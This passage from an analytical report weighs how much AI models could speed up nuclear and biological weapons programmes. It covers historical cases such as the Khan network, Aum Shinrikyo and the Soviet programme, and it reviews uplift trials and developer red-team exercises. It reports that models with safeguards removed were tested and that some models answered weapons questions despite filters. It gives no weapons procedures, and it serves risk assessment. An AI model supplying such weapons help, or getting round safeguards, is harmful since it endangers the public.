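**North Korea** took the longest but succeeded. Hymans counts its 2006 test as a failure and dates its success to a second test in 2009. Montgomery treats 2006 as the first test and points out that it used plutonium, so Khan's help with uranium enrichment cannot have made the test happen sooner. His help mattered later, probably by enlarging the stockpile. North Korea chose a better centrifuge design than Iran and Libya did, and moved quickly to make the parts at home. So outside help can work when the recipient has factories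 and a government determined to use them.

The reason the whole project took nearly thirty years is less clear. An adviser might have helped diagnose what went wrong in 2006 and shortened the three-year wait for the next test, although politics may explain some of that delay.

### What the scholars disagree about

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability if designers retired without training successors. Their best evidence comes from states that tried to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it. Soviet scientists were excellent, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had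 needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

On this view, a chatbot's written answers would help a weapons programme as Fuchs's information did, and could cover more, but they would not replace practice. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, even in the United States. But the Soviet case doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because producing plutonium in a country ruined by war also took an enormous effort. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede in their newspaper summary that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a programme and makes it more expensive but probably does not stop it.

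Ordinary equipment can also replace tacit knowledge. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", and now laboratories buy a machine. If AI could make weapons skills routine in the same way, the barrier would fall. But thousands of biologists used PCR openly and compared results, whereas few people do weapons work and they publish very little about it.

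R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former US government adviser, thinks the technical barrier fell long ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he argues that wider access to information and better design and manufacturing tools should in time let even developing countries enrich uranium, and that this has probably already happened. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. By his count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources (Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014).

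Most countries that developed the technology, including Italy and Sweden, never built weapons, and Kemp thinks they preferred good relations with the rest of the world. His claim that enrichment is now surprisingly easy is compatible with Hymans's findings, because Kemp looks at whether a state could develop the machines and Hymans at how long it took to finish a bomb. Kemp also agrees with Hymans that a state must know how to run a research programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose institutions held them back.

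If Kemp is right, AI has come too late to make much difference at this stage. The two-year average that Montgomery cites is Kemp's own estimate, and a country that needs only two years to develop a machine can save at most two. An AI adviser could still help it get a full-scale plant working. AI might have a larger effect on what governments want, if it made a bomb look cheap enough to be worth the diplomatic consequences.

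Foreign help has often disappointed its recipients, and Montgomery has argued in earlier work that it can even slow a programme down. States passed sensitive nuclear technology to others at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. The technology tends to suit the supplier's industry rather than the recipient's, and a recipient that cannot make its own parts stays dependent on the supplier. He also notes that the states that ask for help are often those least able to use it, which makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a weak programme might have failed with or without help. Pakistan's six years are stronger evidence, but only from a single case.

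An AI adviser could mislead a government in the same way, by recommending a method that suits American or European industry. It could also be more useful than Khan's plans, because engineers could tell it what their factories can make and ask it for new advice.

### Montgomery's case that AI will change little

Montgomery's 2025 essay extends this scepticism to AI, 3D printing and remote sensing (surveillance by satellites and drones). He expects such technologies to have a small net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He divides the process into four stages. In diffusion, new users get access to a technology. In adoption, they put it into production or widespread use. Integration means changing existing systems to work with it, and in stabilisation other governments act to contain or reverse the effects.

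A state seeking nuclear weapons can fail at any stage. Export controls, sabotage and better monitoring can keep it from acquiring a technology. Adoption may fail because its engineers lack tacit knowledge, the technology is too complex, or the country lacks the money, industry or mature institutions to absorb it. Integration may fail because a programme built around one production method can't easily switch to another, or because the government is badly run or doesn't want the bomb enough to persist. If the state overcomes these obstacles, other governments can still respond with arms control and stronger norms against nuclear weapons.

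Montgomery tests the argument on the Khan network and concludes that the network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it offered plans, parts and a willing seller. Its customers adopted a poor centrifuge design and struggled to build it. Because their centrifuges used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and tracking the parts from the factory made it possible to intercept a shipload in 2003. Discovery of the network exposed its customers' plans, helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment programme, and led governments to tighten export controls. Montgomery borrows the political scientist Robert Jervis's term "quasi-homeostasis" for this pattern, in which a change provokes reactions that largely cancel it.

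His discussion of AI is mostly about detection. AI can pick out anomalies in satellite data for people to check. Results so far have been mixed, and one attempt to find suspicious activity in news articles missed known risks. Faked images and videos could help a government hide its work. He also mentions that AI could speed up the prototyping of centrifuge parts, but he does not examine a system that answers engineers' questions. For that use, his conclusion depends on an analogy with centrifuges and other hardware.

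The net effect could also be small even if the uplift from AI is large. Suppose AI saved a government three years and better detection delayed it by three. The net effect would be zero, but only because inspectors and intelligence services had improved enough to offset the gain. If they failed to keep up, the government could finish up to three years sooner.

### The reply: AI is not like a centrifuge

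Allison and Herzog reject the analogy with hardware because companies already sell general-purpose AI almost everywhere, so most states probably have people who know how to use it. They compare these people to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of the country's military drone operations. They also expect AI to spread and improve faster than earlier technologies and to pass on tacit knowledge automatically. They think AI and 3D printing together might make foreign suppliers less necessary. Governments once put off by the difficulty of building a bomb might then reconsider.

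Part of their argument is that nobody will develop a specialised AI tool for a nuclear task unless some industry wants to buy it. But companies train general models to be good at all of mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for that, and that training also gives the models skills useful to a weapons programme.

This is a good answer on diffusion, since export controls can hardly keep widely sold software out of a country, but it is less convincing on adoption. The drone racers could already fly drones, which was the skill the army needed, whereas an engineer who uses a chatbot well may not know how to run an enrichment plant. Whether AI can teach that kind of skill is the point in dispute. Allison and Herzog give reasons to expect that it can, but no case in which it has.

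They barely address integration. Bad government did much of the damage to the Libyan and Iraqi programmes, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot would fix that. The reply therefore works best for well-run industrial states, which could make good use of an AI adviser but need one least. Most of them have shown no wish for a bomb.

Allison and Herzog make a stronger case about the reactions that Montgomery relies on. Governments have responded to new routes to the bomb, but often years late. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme until 1991, and the International Atomic Energy Agency got broader inspection powers only after that discovery. A programme that AI had shortened by a few years might finish before governments reacted. Allison and Herzog include this lag in a formal model.

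### An adviser that no past programme had

None of the 17 projects on Hymans's list had an adviser that was always available to answer follow-up questions and help troubleshoot. An engineer could not learn from blueprints why a copy didn't work. Suppliers knew more but had interests of their own, and Dennis suspects that Khan might have sold slightly defective equipment to customers who couldn't detect the faults. Human experts were the best source of help, and Iran apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to instruct its engineers. But such people are rare, and the US government has run programmes to keep them from taking this kind of work.

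The closest parallel to an AI adviser may come from outside weapons work. In the 1930s, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Dennis writes that other laboratories often could not build one from the papers alone and had to hire someone who had worked on one at Berkeley. A language model can draw on the published papers. It can also do part of what that person did, by suggesting what to check next and revising its suggestions when told the result. But it has never built the machine, usually can't see or hear it running, and has no access to the secret records of what went wrong in earlier weapons programmes.

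Past programmes got their advice from documents or people, so they can't show which of the two AI more closely resembles. If AI is mostly like the papers, it would save a government little time, and almost none in a country run like Gaddafi's Libya. If it is more like the Berkeley graduate, Iraq and Pakistan are the better comparisons, and a state with a plant and a competent staff might get the plant working a few years sooner.

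## Terrorist groups and state biological programmes in history

Very few small groups have tried to make biological weapons, and the one that tried hardest failed despite having money, laboratories and trained scientists. Its failure casts doubt on the usual assumption that such groups could make these weapons if they knew how. The Soviet Union had far more of all three resources, and its programme lasted over sixty years and produced weapons. Even so, its scientists struggled to transfer knowledge from one of their own plants to another.

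### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and grew into a cult with about 10,000 members in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided to bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive uncovered outside a government. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own production sites. The head of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then begun doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

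Between 1990 and 1993 the cult made material that it hoped contained botulinum toxin or anthrax, and sprayed it in and around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. Bleek thinks this is most likely because the cult never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. He expects the cult would have failed at a later stage even with a harmful strain, because its methods were crude and its chief biologist had no practical feel for working with bacteria.

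Missing knowledge was part of the problem, and a good adviser might have pointed it out. But the cult already had reason to think its first product was harmless. It did not sicken mice, or a member who reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. Asahara's followers sprayed it anyway. A warning from an AI system would have made a difference only if they had been more willing to heed it than their own tests.

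The programme also depended on Asahara's whims, which Bleek considers the main reason for its revival in 1992. Bleek describes a group that lost interest quickly and gave little thought to technical problems. Fear of the police interrupted the work too. In 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid, although the police knew nothing about the weapons.

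Aum did better with chemistry than with biology. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a long study of the cult, said at the study's launch that the difference was that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

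This comparison is useful because the cult's money, leader and secrecy were the same in both cases. It is imperfect because different scientists led the two efforts, but it suggests that poor organisation alone does not explain the biological failure. It also suggests that better advice might have steered Aum away from biology. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

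Most of these details come from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Bleek worked on the study's early stages, so his account is not an independent check. Without those interviews, Rosenau (2001) had concluded in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people claimed. Bleek agrees that it is hard, but thinks Aum's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further.

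### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist whom Pakistan's nuclear programme had dismissed for his militant views. Peter Bergen describes the meeting in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy. Bin Laden claimed to have fissile material, and Mahmood showed him a sketch of how to build a bomb. The claim was almost certainly false. Al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste, so it lacked the material for a bomb even though it had found an expert willing to talk.

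Aum had got no further. It bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium, which would have been only the first step towards fissile material. Both cases support the nuclear half of the usual argument, since the bottleneck was fissile material and advice did not remove it.

Al-Qaeda also started a small anthrax project in Afghanistan, but the American invasion in late 2001 ended it before it produced a weapon. The project had so little time that its failure is poor evidence of what the group lacked.

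Later groups in Iraq and Syria had more time and turned to chemicals. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. A CIA officer who worked against the network told Bergen that the deaths came from the blasts, not the chlorine. The branch grew into the Islamic State, which at its height had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations.

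The Islamic State's record is the strongest evidence that terrorist groups lack more than know-how. It had territory, income and tens of thousands of recruits from around the world, but produced only crude weapons. However, it was fighting several armies at the time, so a group that held territory in peace might do better.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial, and some scientists have questioned the case against him.

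If the FBI was right, Ivins succeeded alone where a rich cult had failed. He already had years of laboratory practice and access to secure facilities and dangerous material, so AI could have added little. The case supports the worry about trained individuals but is much weaker evidence about novices. It also blurs the line between states and non-state actors, because a government had paid for the laboratory and the training.

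Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed 49 people with guns in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. This is good evidence that guns are the easier way to kill, but weaker evidence of how many people an expert could kill with anthrax, because the sender may not have been trying to kill as many as possible.

### The Soviet programme

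The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme from 1928 until at least 1992, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, while diplomats were completing a treaty to ban such weapons, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion. The enlarged programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

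Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected, estimated that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 70,000 people. Jonathan Tucker repeats the figure in *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999). Some 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, but only about 9,000 of its staff were scientists and engineers. Alibek's estimate is hard to check, but even a tenth of that workforce would be far larger than the staff of any terrorist group's biological programme.

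The Soviet programme produced weapons, and by 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them. After 1971 its main aim was to use genetic engineering to make pathogens more useful to the military, but Leitenberg reports that the 1990 stockpiles still contained only unmodified strains. Soviet laboratories had created modified strains, so the research seems to have been much more advanced than the weapons the army held.

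Moving work from one site to another was especially slow. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, gives the best-known example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive written instructions to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and expertise took three more years. The whole effort took five years, and the result differed from the original.

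Stepnogorsk had the instructions, the material, the plant and a professional staff, so it is one of the best cases for isolating the effect of tacit knowledge. It also suggests how a state might gain from AI. An AI adviser might have done part of the visitors' job by answering questions, and the staff could have tried its suggestions the same day. But three of the five years went on experiments at the site, and AI could at best have reduced the number of experiments. It might plausibly have saved a year or two, for a programme that already had nearly everything else.

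The Soviet government had laboratories, staff and decades to work in, but missing know-how still slowed it down. Aum could not have used help with know-how nearly as well as the Soviet programme could. This is the main historical reason to think that biology is wrongly treated as the field of small groups in the usual argument.

Soviet leaders also hid the full extent of the programme from Western governments until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The treaty that banned biological weapons could not have exposed it, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed the on-site inspections that Britain proposed. The treaty still has no equivalent of nuclear safeguards. A government that used AI to speed up a biological programme would therefore run less risk of discovery than one that used it to enrich uranium.

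When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost their pay, and many officials feared that other governments would hire them. Tucker reports that Iran offered some of them up to $5,000 a month, more than they could earn in a year at home, and that at least five were said to have gone. There was no mass departure, partly because few Russians wanted to leave their families. Leitenberg concluded fifteen years later that virtually no proliferation had come from the programme. The experts were reluctant to move, but their advice could still have been useful. A chatbot can give advice without anyone having to move, although its makers can train it to refuse.

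### Organisation and tacit knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley argues that these cases follow a pattern. Her work, including the book *Barriers to bioweapons*, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She thinks outsiders overrate equipment and written instructions, and underrate how much effort it takes to build a team that can learn.

She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a list of laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some of it is personal skill that people may not know they have. Some is spread across a team, so no member has all of it and much of it is lost when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits also matter because they determine whether people share what they learn.

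Secrecy makes all of this harder. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in an article also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, finds that the same obstacles held back the smaller programmes of South Africa and Aum, and that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge within it. Secrecy hindered the Soviet programme too. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that it was more secret than even the nuclear programme. But a government can hide a whole institute and let its staff talk to each other, while a terrorist cell that grows to that size will probably attract the police.

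In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan, Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make a militarily useful weapon. In *AI and bio-threat assessments*, Vogel accepts that AI could become a concern for biological weapons but calls the possibility distant.

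This evidence has limits. Former weapons scientists may overstate how special their skills were. The Soviet plants were also trying to supply an army with a reliable product, while a terrorist might accept something much worse. The idea of tacit knowledge can also become so broad that it explains any failure in hindsight. *Bioweapons proliferation*, another study of the Kazakh case, acknowledges that existing accounts of tacit knowledge are too imprecise to assess particular threats.

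### The reply: the barrier is lower than it was

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, that tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than this. They think words can convey the important elements of technical work, and that AI models can supply those words. After long exchanges with three models from 2024, they concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, quotes them and RAND's president as saying that advances in technology are also removing barriers such as access to laboratories.

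The Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik carried out difficult chemical work to make a bomb. He is a good example of what a determined person can do, but the work was chemistry, which Danzig thinks a trained person can do from a recipe. Breivik also recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained anthrax or could have produced it.

Ouagrham-Gormley shares the worry that beginners cannot spot an AI system's errors, and argues that even correct advice does not give anyone the judgement to adapt a method to local conditions. She also points out that people have predicted since the 1980s that some new technology would make biological weapons easy, and that most assessments cover only the design of an agent, not the stages that follow.

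The history of failed predictions is a reason for caution, but unlike the earlier technologies, AI can answer questions. The disagreement is about how often its answers are useful to someone who can't judge them, and neither the biological nor the nuclear cases can settle that.

Automation could matter more than advice from AI. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* argues that AI may not transform the risk, but could wear down the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. A standard process would need less of the local adaptation that took three years in Kazakhstan.

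Models already do well on tests of biological knowledge, and some also answer questions about weapons. Bergen reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 models and judged that a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. The test assessed the quality of the answers, and only laboratory trials with novices can show what people manage to do with them.

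### How many groups want such weapons

Most terrorists have shown no interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 paper by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why. Guns and several types of bomb have accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. They are cheap and reliable, whereas a failed experiment wastes scarce money and may expose the group. An epidemic might also kill the group's own supporters, which matters even to a group as violent as the Islamic State.

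The exceptions are people with no supporters to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian worry most about apocalyptic cults like Aum and about individuals who hate society as a whole, whom the FBI now calls "nihilistic violent extremists". These individuals usually act alone or in small cells. The people most likely to want a biological weapon may therefore be among the least able to build the kind of team Ouagrham-Gormley describes, so AI would matter most if it could replace that team.

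Terrorist groups have plenty of educated members. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had been to university. More than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. Engineers may find it easier than most people to use an AI system well, but their training does little to prepare them for growing bacteria, which even Aum's virologist struggled to do.

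Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, who said they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of the Islamic State had come to train them. Bergen notes that none of this concerned weapons of mass destruction, but it shows that groups have used AI for more than propaganda. Indian investigators also say that a man accused over a 2025 bombing in Delhi had used ChatGPT to learn about making explosive devices.

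Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers somewhat more competent, but not to produce many highly sophisticated attacks. So far, groups have used AI to get better at what they already do. Some might also be encouraged by it to try a method they had thought too difficult, although the Boko Haram interviews contain no sign of that.

Governments do not automatically want biological weapons either. The United States closed its programme in 1969, and officials considered the weapons of little military use. Cross and Carus (2025) weigh technology against military usefulness and bureaucratic politics in explaining whether states adopt such weapons. Politics mattered a great deal in the Soviet programme. According to Zilinskas, leading biologists promoted its expansion partly because military money would bring modern genetics to Soviet science, which lagged behind. A powerful general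 supported them, and intelligence reports probably exaggerated the American threat. Scientists or officials could similarly use the promise of AI to win support for a new programme, even before anyone knew whether the technology worked.

### What a few failures can prove

Aum sprayed its material many times, but the same people repeated the same mistakes, so those attempts count as little more than one case. Al-Qaeda's biological project was cut short, and the anthrax letters were the work of an expert, if the FBI was right. These cases give little basis for estimating how often a determined group would succeed.

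The number of years without a disaster is more informative, although, as with nuclear terrorism, it rules out only the higher estimates of risk. No terrorist group has killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon in the 36 years since Aum first tried. If the risk of such an attack were 8 percent a year, the chance of going 36 years without one would be only about 5 percent, but at 2 percent a year it would be nearly 50 percent.

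Unknown attempts make the record harder to interpret. Nobody noticed Aum's first biological attacks at the time. When neighbours complained about a later one, the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. Other groups may have failed without anyone finding out. If so, more people want these weapons than the known cases suggest, but each attempt is less likely to succeed.

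Aum failed for several reasons at once, and removing one would probably have left the others in place. The Soviet programme had one well-documented delay but otherwise worked, and shortening that delay would have produced a weapon sooner. Although this comparison rests on two main cases, their details are a reason to expect AI to help states more than terrorist groups.

All these cases also predate current AI systems, and learning from new ones would be slow. Suppose AI doubled the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack by a non-state group from 2 to 4 percent. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from 82 to 66 percent, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence about whether AI had increased the risk.

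## Tests of what AI adds for novices and for experts

Researchers can get an answer sooner from experiments than from history. They let some people use an AI system, restrict others to the internet, and compare what each group achieves. Nearly all the published experiments concern biology, and most tested beginners.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that stand in for difficult work with viruses. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

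Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions and had to find out which materials and equipment to use. Staff taught them laboratory safety and, before they were randomly assigned to groups, the basics of using AI, but nothing about the tasks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

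The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hindered people, and with so few successes the result can't rule out a real benefit either.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than novices achieved, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

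AI looks more useful on narrower measures. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. In the task where AI seemed to help most, 69 percent succeeded with it and 55 percent without, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and make more progress, but they rarely finished. Some participants might have finished if they had had another eight weeks.

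### What the interval allows

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 86 percent chance that AI helps at all.

Suppose 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at a task using the internet alone. The best estimate is that AI would raise this to 28, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. At the low end, AI would make novices less likely to succeed, perhaps by giving them wrong advice that they couldn't recognise. The high end would be a serious increase in ability. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold effect from these models, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the trial had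 produced few successes, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

Someone making a weapon has to complete many tasks, but the gains from AI may not multiply across them. The same model's estimate for the whole core sequence is that success is only 1.32 times as likely with AI, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the gains multiplied, three tasks at 1.42 each would make success nearly three times as likely. One possible reason for the lower estimate is that the few people able to finish all three tasks were skilled enough to do well with or without AI.

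These figures suggest that the chain model probably overstated the biological group's gain, at least for AI models from mid-2025. In that model, AI quadrupled the group's knowledge. If AI multiplied it by 1.42 instead, the group's yearly gain would fall to about a seventh of the newcomer state's. At 2.62, it would be about half. This check is rough, because success at a laboratory task is an imperfect measure of knowledge and the state's figures are still invented.

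A real group would face obstacles that the trial removed. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, and they never had to join the tasks into one project. But a real group could also work for longer than eight weeks, use AI at any hour, and use a better model. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Hong and colleagues had expected one task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves. This complicates the argument that the need for tacit knowledge keeps small groups out. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners can learn some hands-on skill by watching someone else. However, this was one basic skill in a well-equipped laboratory, which is very different from the team knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley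 describes.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Its members benefit from a finding of little uplift. However, Hong and colleagues registered the main measure before the trial began, which left little room to adjust the result afterwards.

### Large gains on screen

Tests on a computer had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison.

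The experts in that comparison worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The result shows that AI can bring a novice up to the level of an unaided expert on an exam. It doesn't show how much the experts would have gained from AI, which is what matters for a government with experts on its staff.

Most of the written answers came from ten people without a science background, who alternated between working with and without AI. This design controls for differences in ability, but ten people is a small sample. The other 47 participants had scientific training and could program, and most of them did a single long task.

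Developers have run similar tests on their own models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and another also had Claude with its model safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined. RAND published an early example of this kind of exercise in 2024, a red-team study that Hong and colleagues class as text-based planning work.

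Neither the models nor their safeguards explain the difference between the on-screen and laboratory results. Hong's and Zhang's participants used much the same generation of models. Hong and colleagues had switched the filters off, and about 90 percent of Zhang's participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

This is partly because experts write the exam questions, which typically name the problem in technical terms and contain the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it, often without knowing which details matter. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so even in on-screen tests, novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

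The records from the laboratory trial also suggest that people had trouble getting good help from AI. In the task that needed the most technical design, the models frequently gave wrong details. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed in the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

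Exams also give partial credit. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. The average score was 0.27 without the model and as high as 0.68 with it. People using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using an older model. If any one of those errors would ruin the work, a much higher score may not make success more likely.

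### Skilled teams

If novices gain little because they can't judge the answers, trained people should gain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, makes the clearest claim of this kind, stating that without model safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic based this claim, which covers chemical and biological weapons, on several small exercises rather than a single trial.

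In one exercise, five teams planned a hypothetical biological attack. Each had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from AI at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production. When Anthropic tested the plans, it found critical gaps in every one. Aum's biological programme probably failed at acquisition, so the exercise suggests that AI would help even a better-trained team less at that stage than at most others.

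Anthropic describes no comparison group for those teams, so the estimate of their uplift is largely their own. A related chemistry exercise compared seven chemists who worked with the model to three who had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, but three people are too few to measure the effect precisely.

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from a defensive exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialized in the subject, yet two of the three pairs without a subject specialist outscored every pair that had one. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but nobody did the task without AI to check this.

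Expert reviewers thought that Mythos 5 made experts faster and gave them useful knowledge from neighbouring fields. It also made serious mistakes and preferred complicated designs to simple ones, and its laboratory protocols were superficial until an expert refined them. In chemistry, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. These findings are consistent with AI doing more to extend what trained teams can do than to replace training.

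Anthropic's September 2026 card for the next model, Mythos 5.1, comes closer to comparing experts with people who know less. Anthropic asked specialists in biology, chemistry and biosecurity to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert a useful amount of time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The experts rated most of their own scenarios largely feasible.

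Anthropic gave similar instructions to a group of its own science fellows, whose plans received much lower ratings. The model contributed a good deal to their designs, but the plans had large gaps in laboratory methods and operations. Across the exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them into their own work.

This fits the view that experts gain more from AI, but doesn't prove it. Even without AI, experts would presumably write better plans than the fellows, so there could be a wide gap in quality even if both groups received the same uplift. Anthropic reports no plans that either group wrote without AI. The fellows were also not true novices, since they relied on their own scientific knowledge to ask useful questions.

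When Anthropic repeated the plant biology exercise, the specialists scored slightly higher this time, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. With only five or six teams in each exercise, the change in ranking means little. Both results suggest that AI can close much of the gap between an ordinary biologist and a specialist, at least on paper. That would matter most to a government or wealthy group that can hire biologists but can't recruit the few people with rare expertise. An established state programme already has such people, so it would mainly gain speed.

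*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review by MCNAIR, notes that Anthropic relied mostly on these human exercises when it judged that the model falls short of its higher biological threshold. Such ratings can vary a lot between raters. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero.

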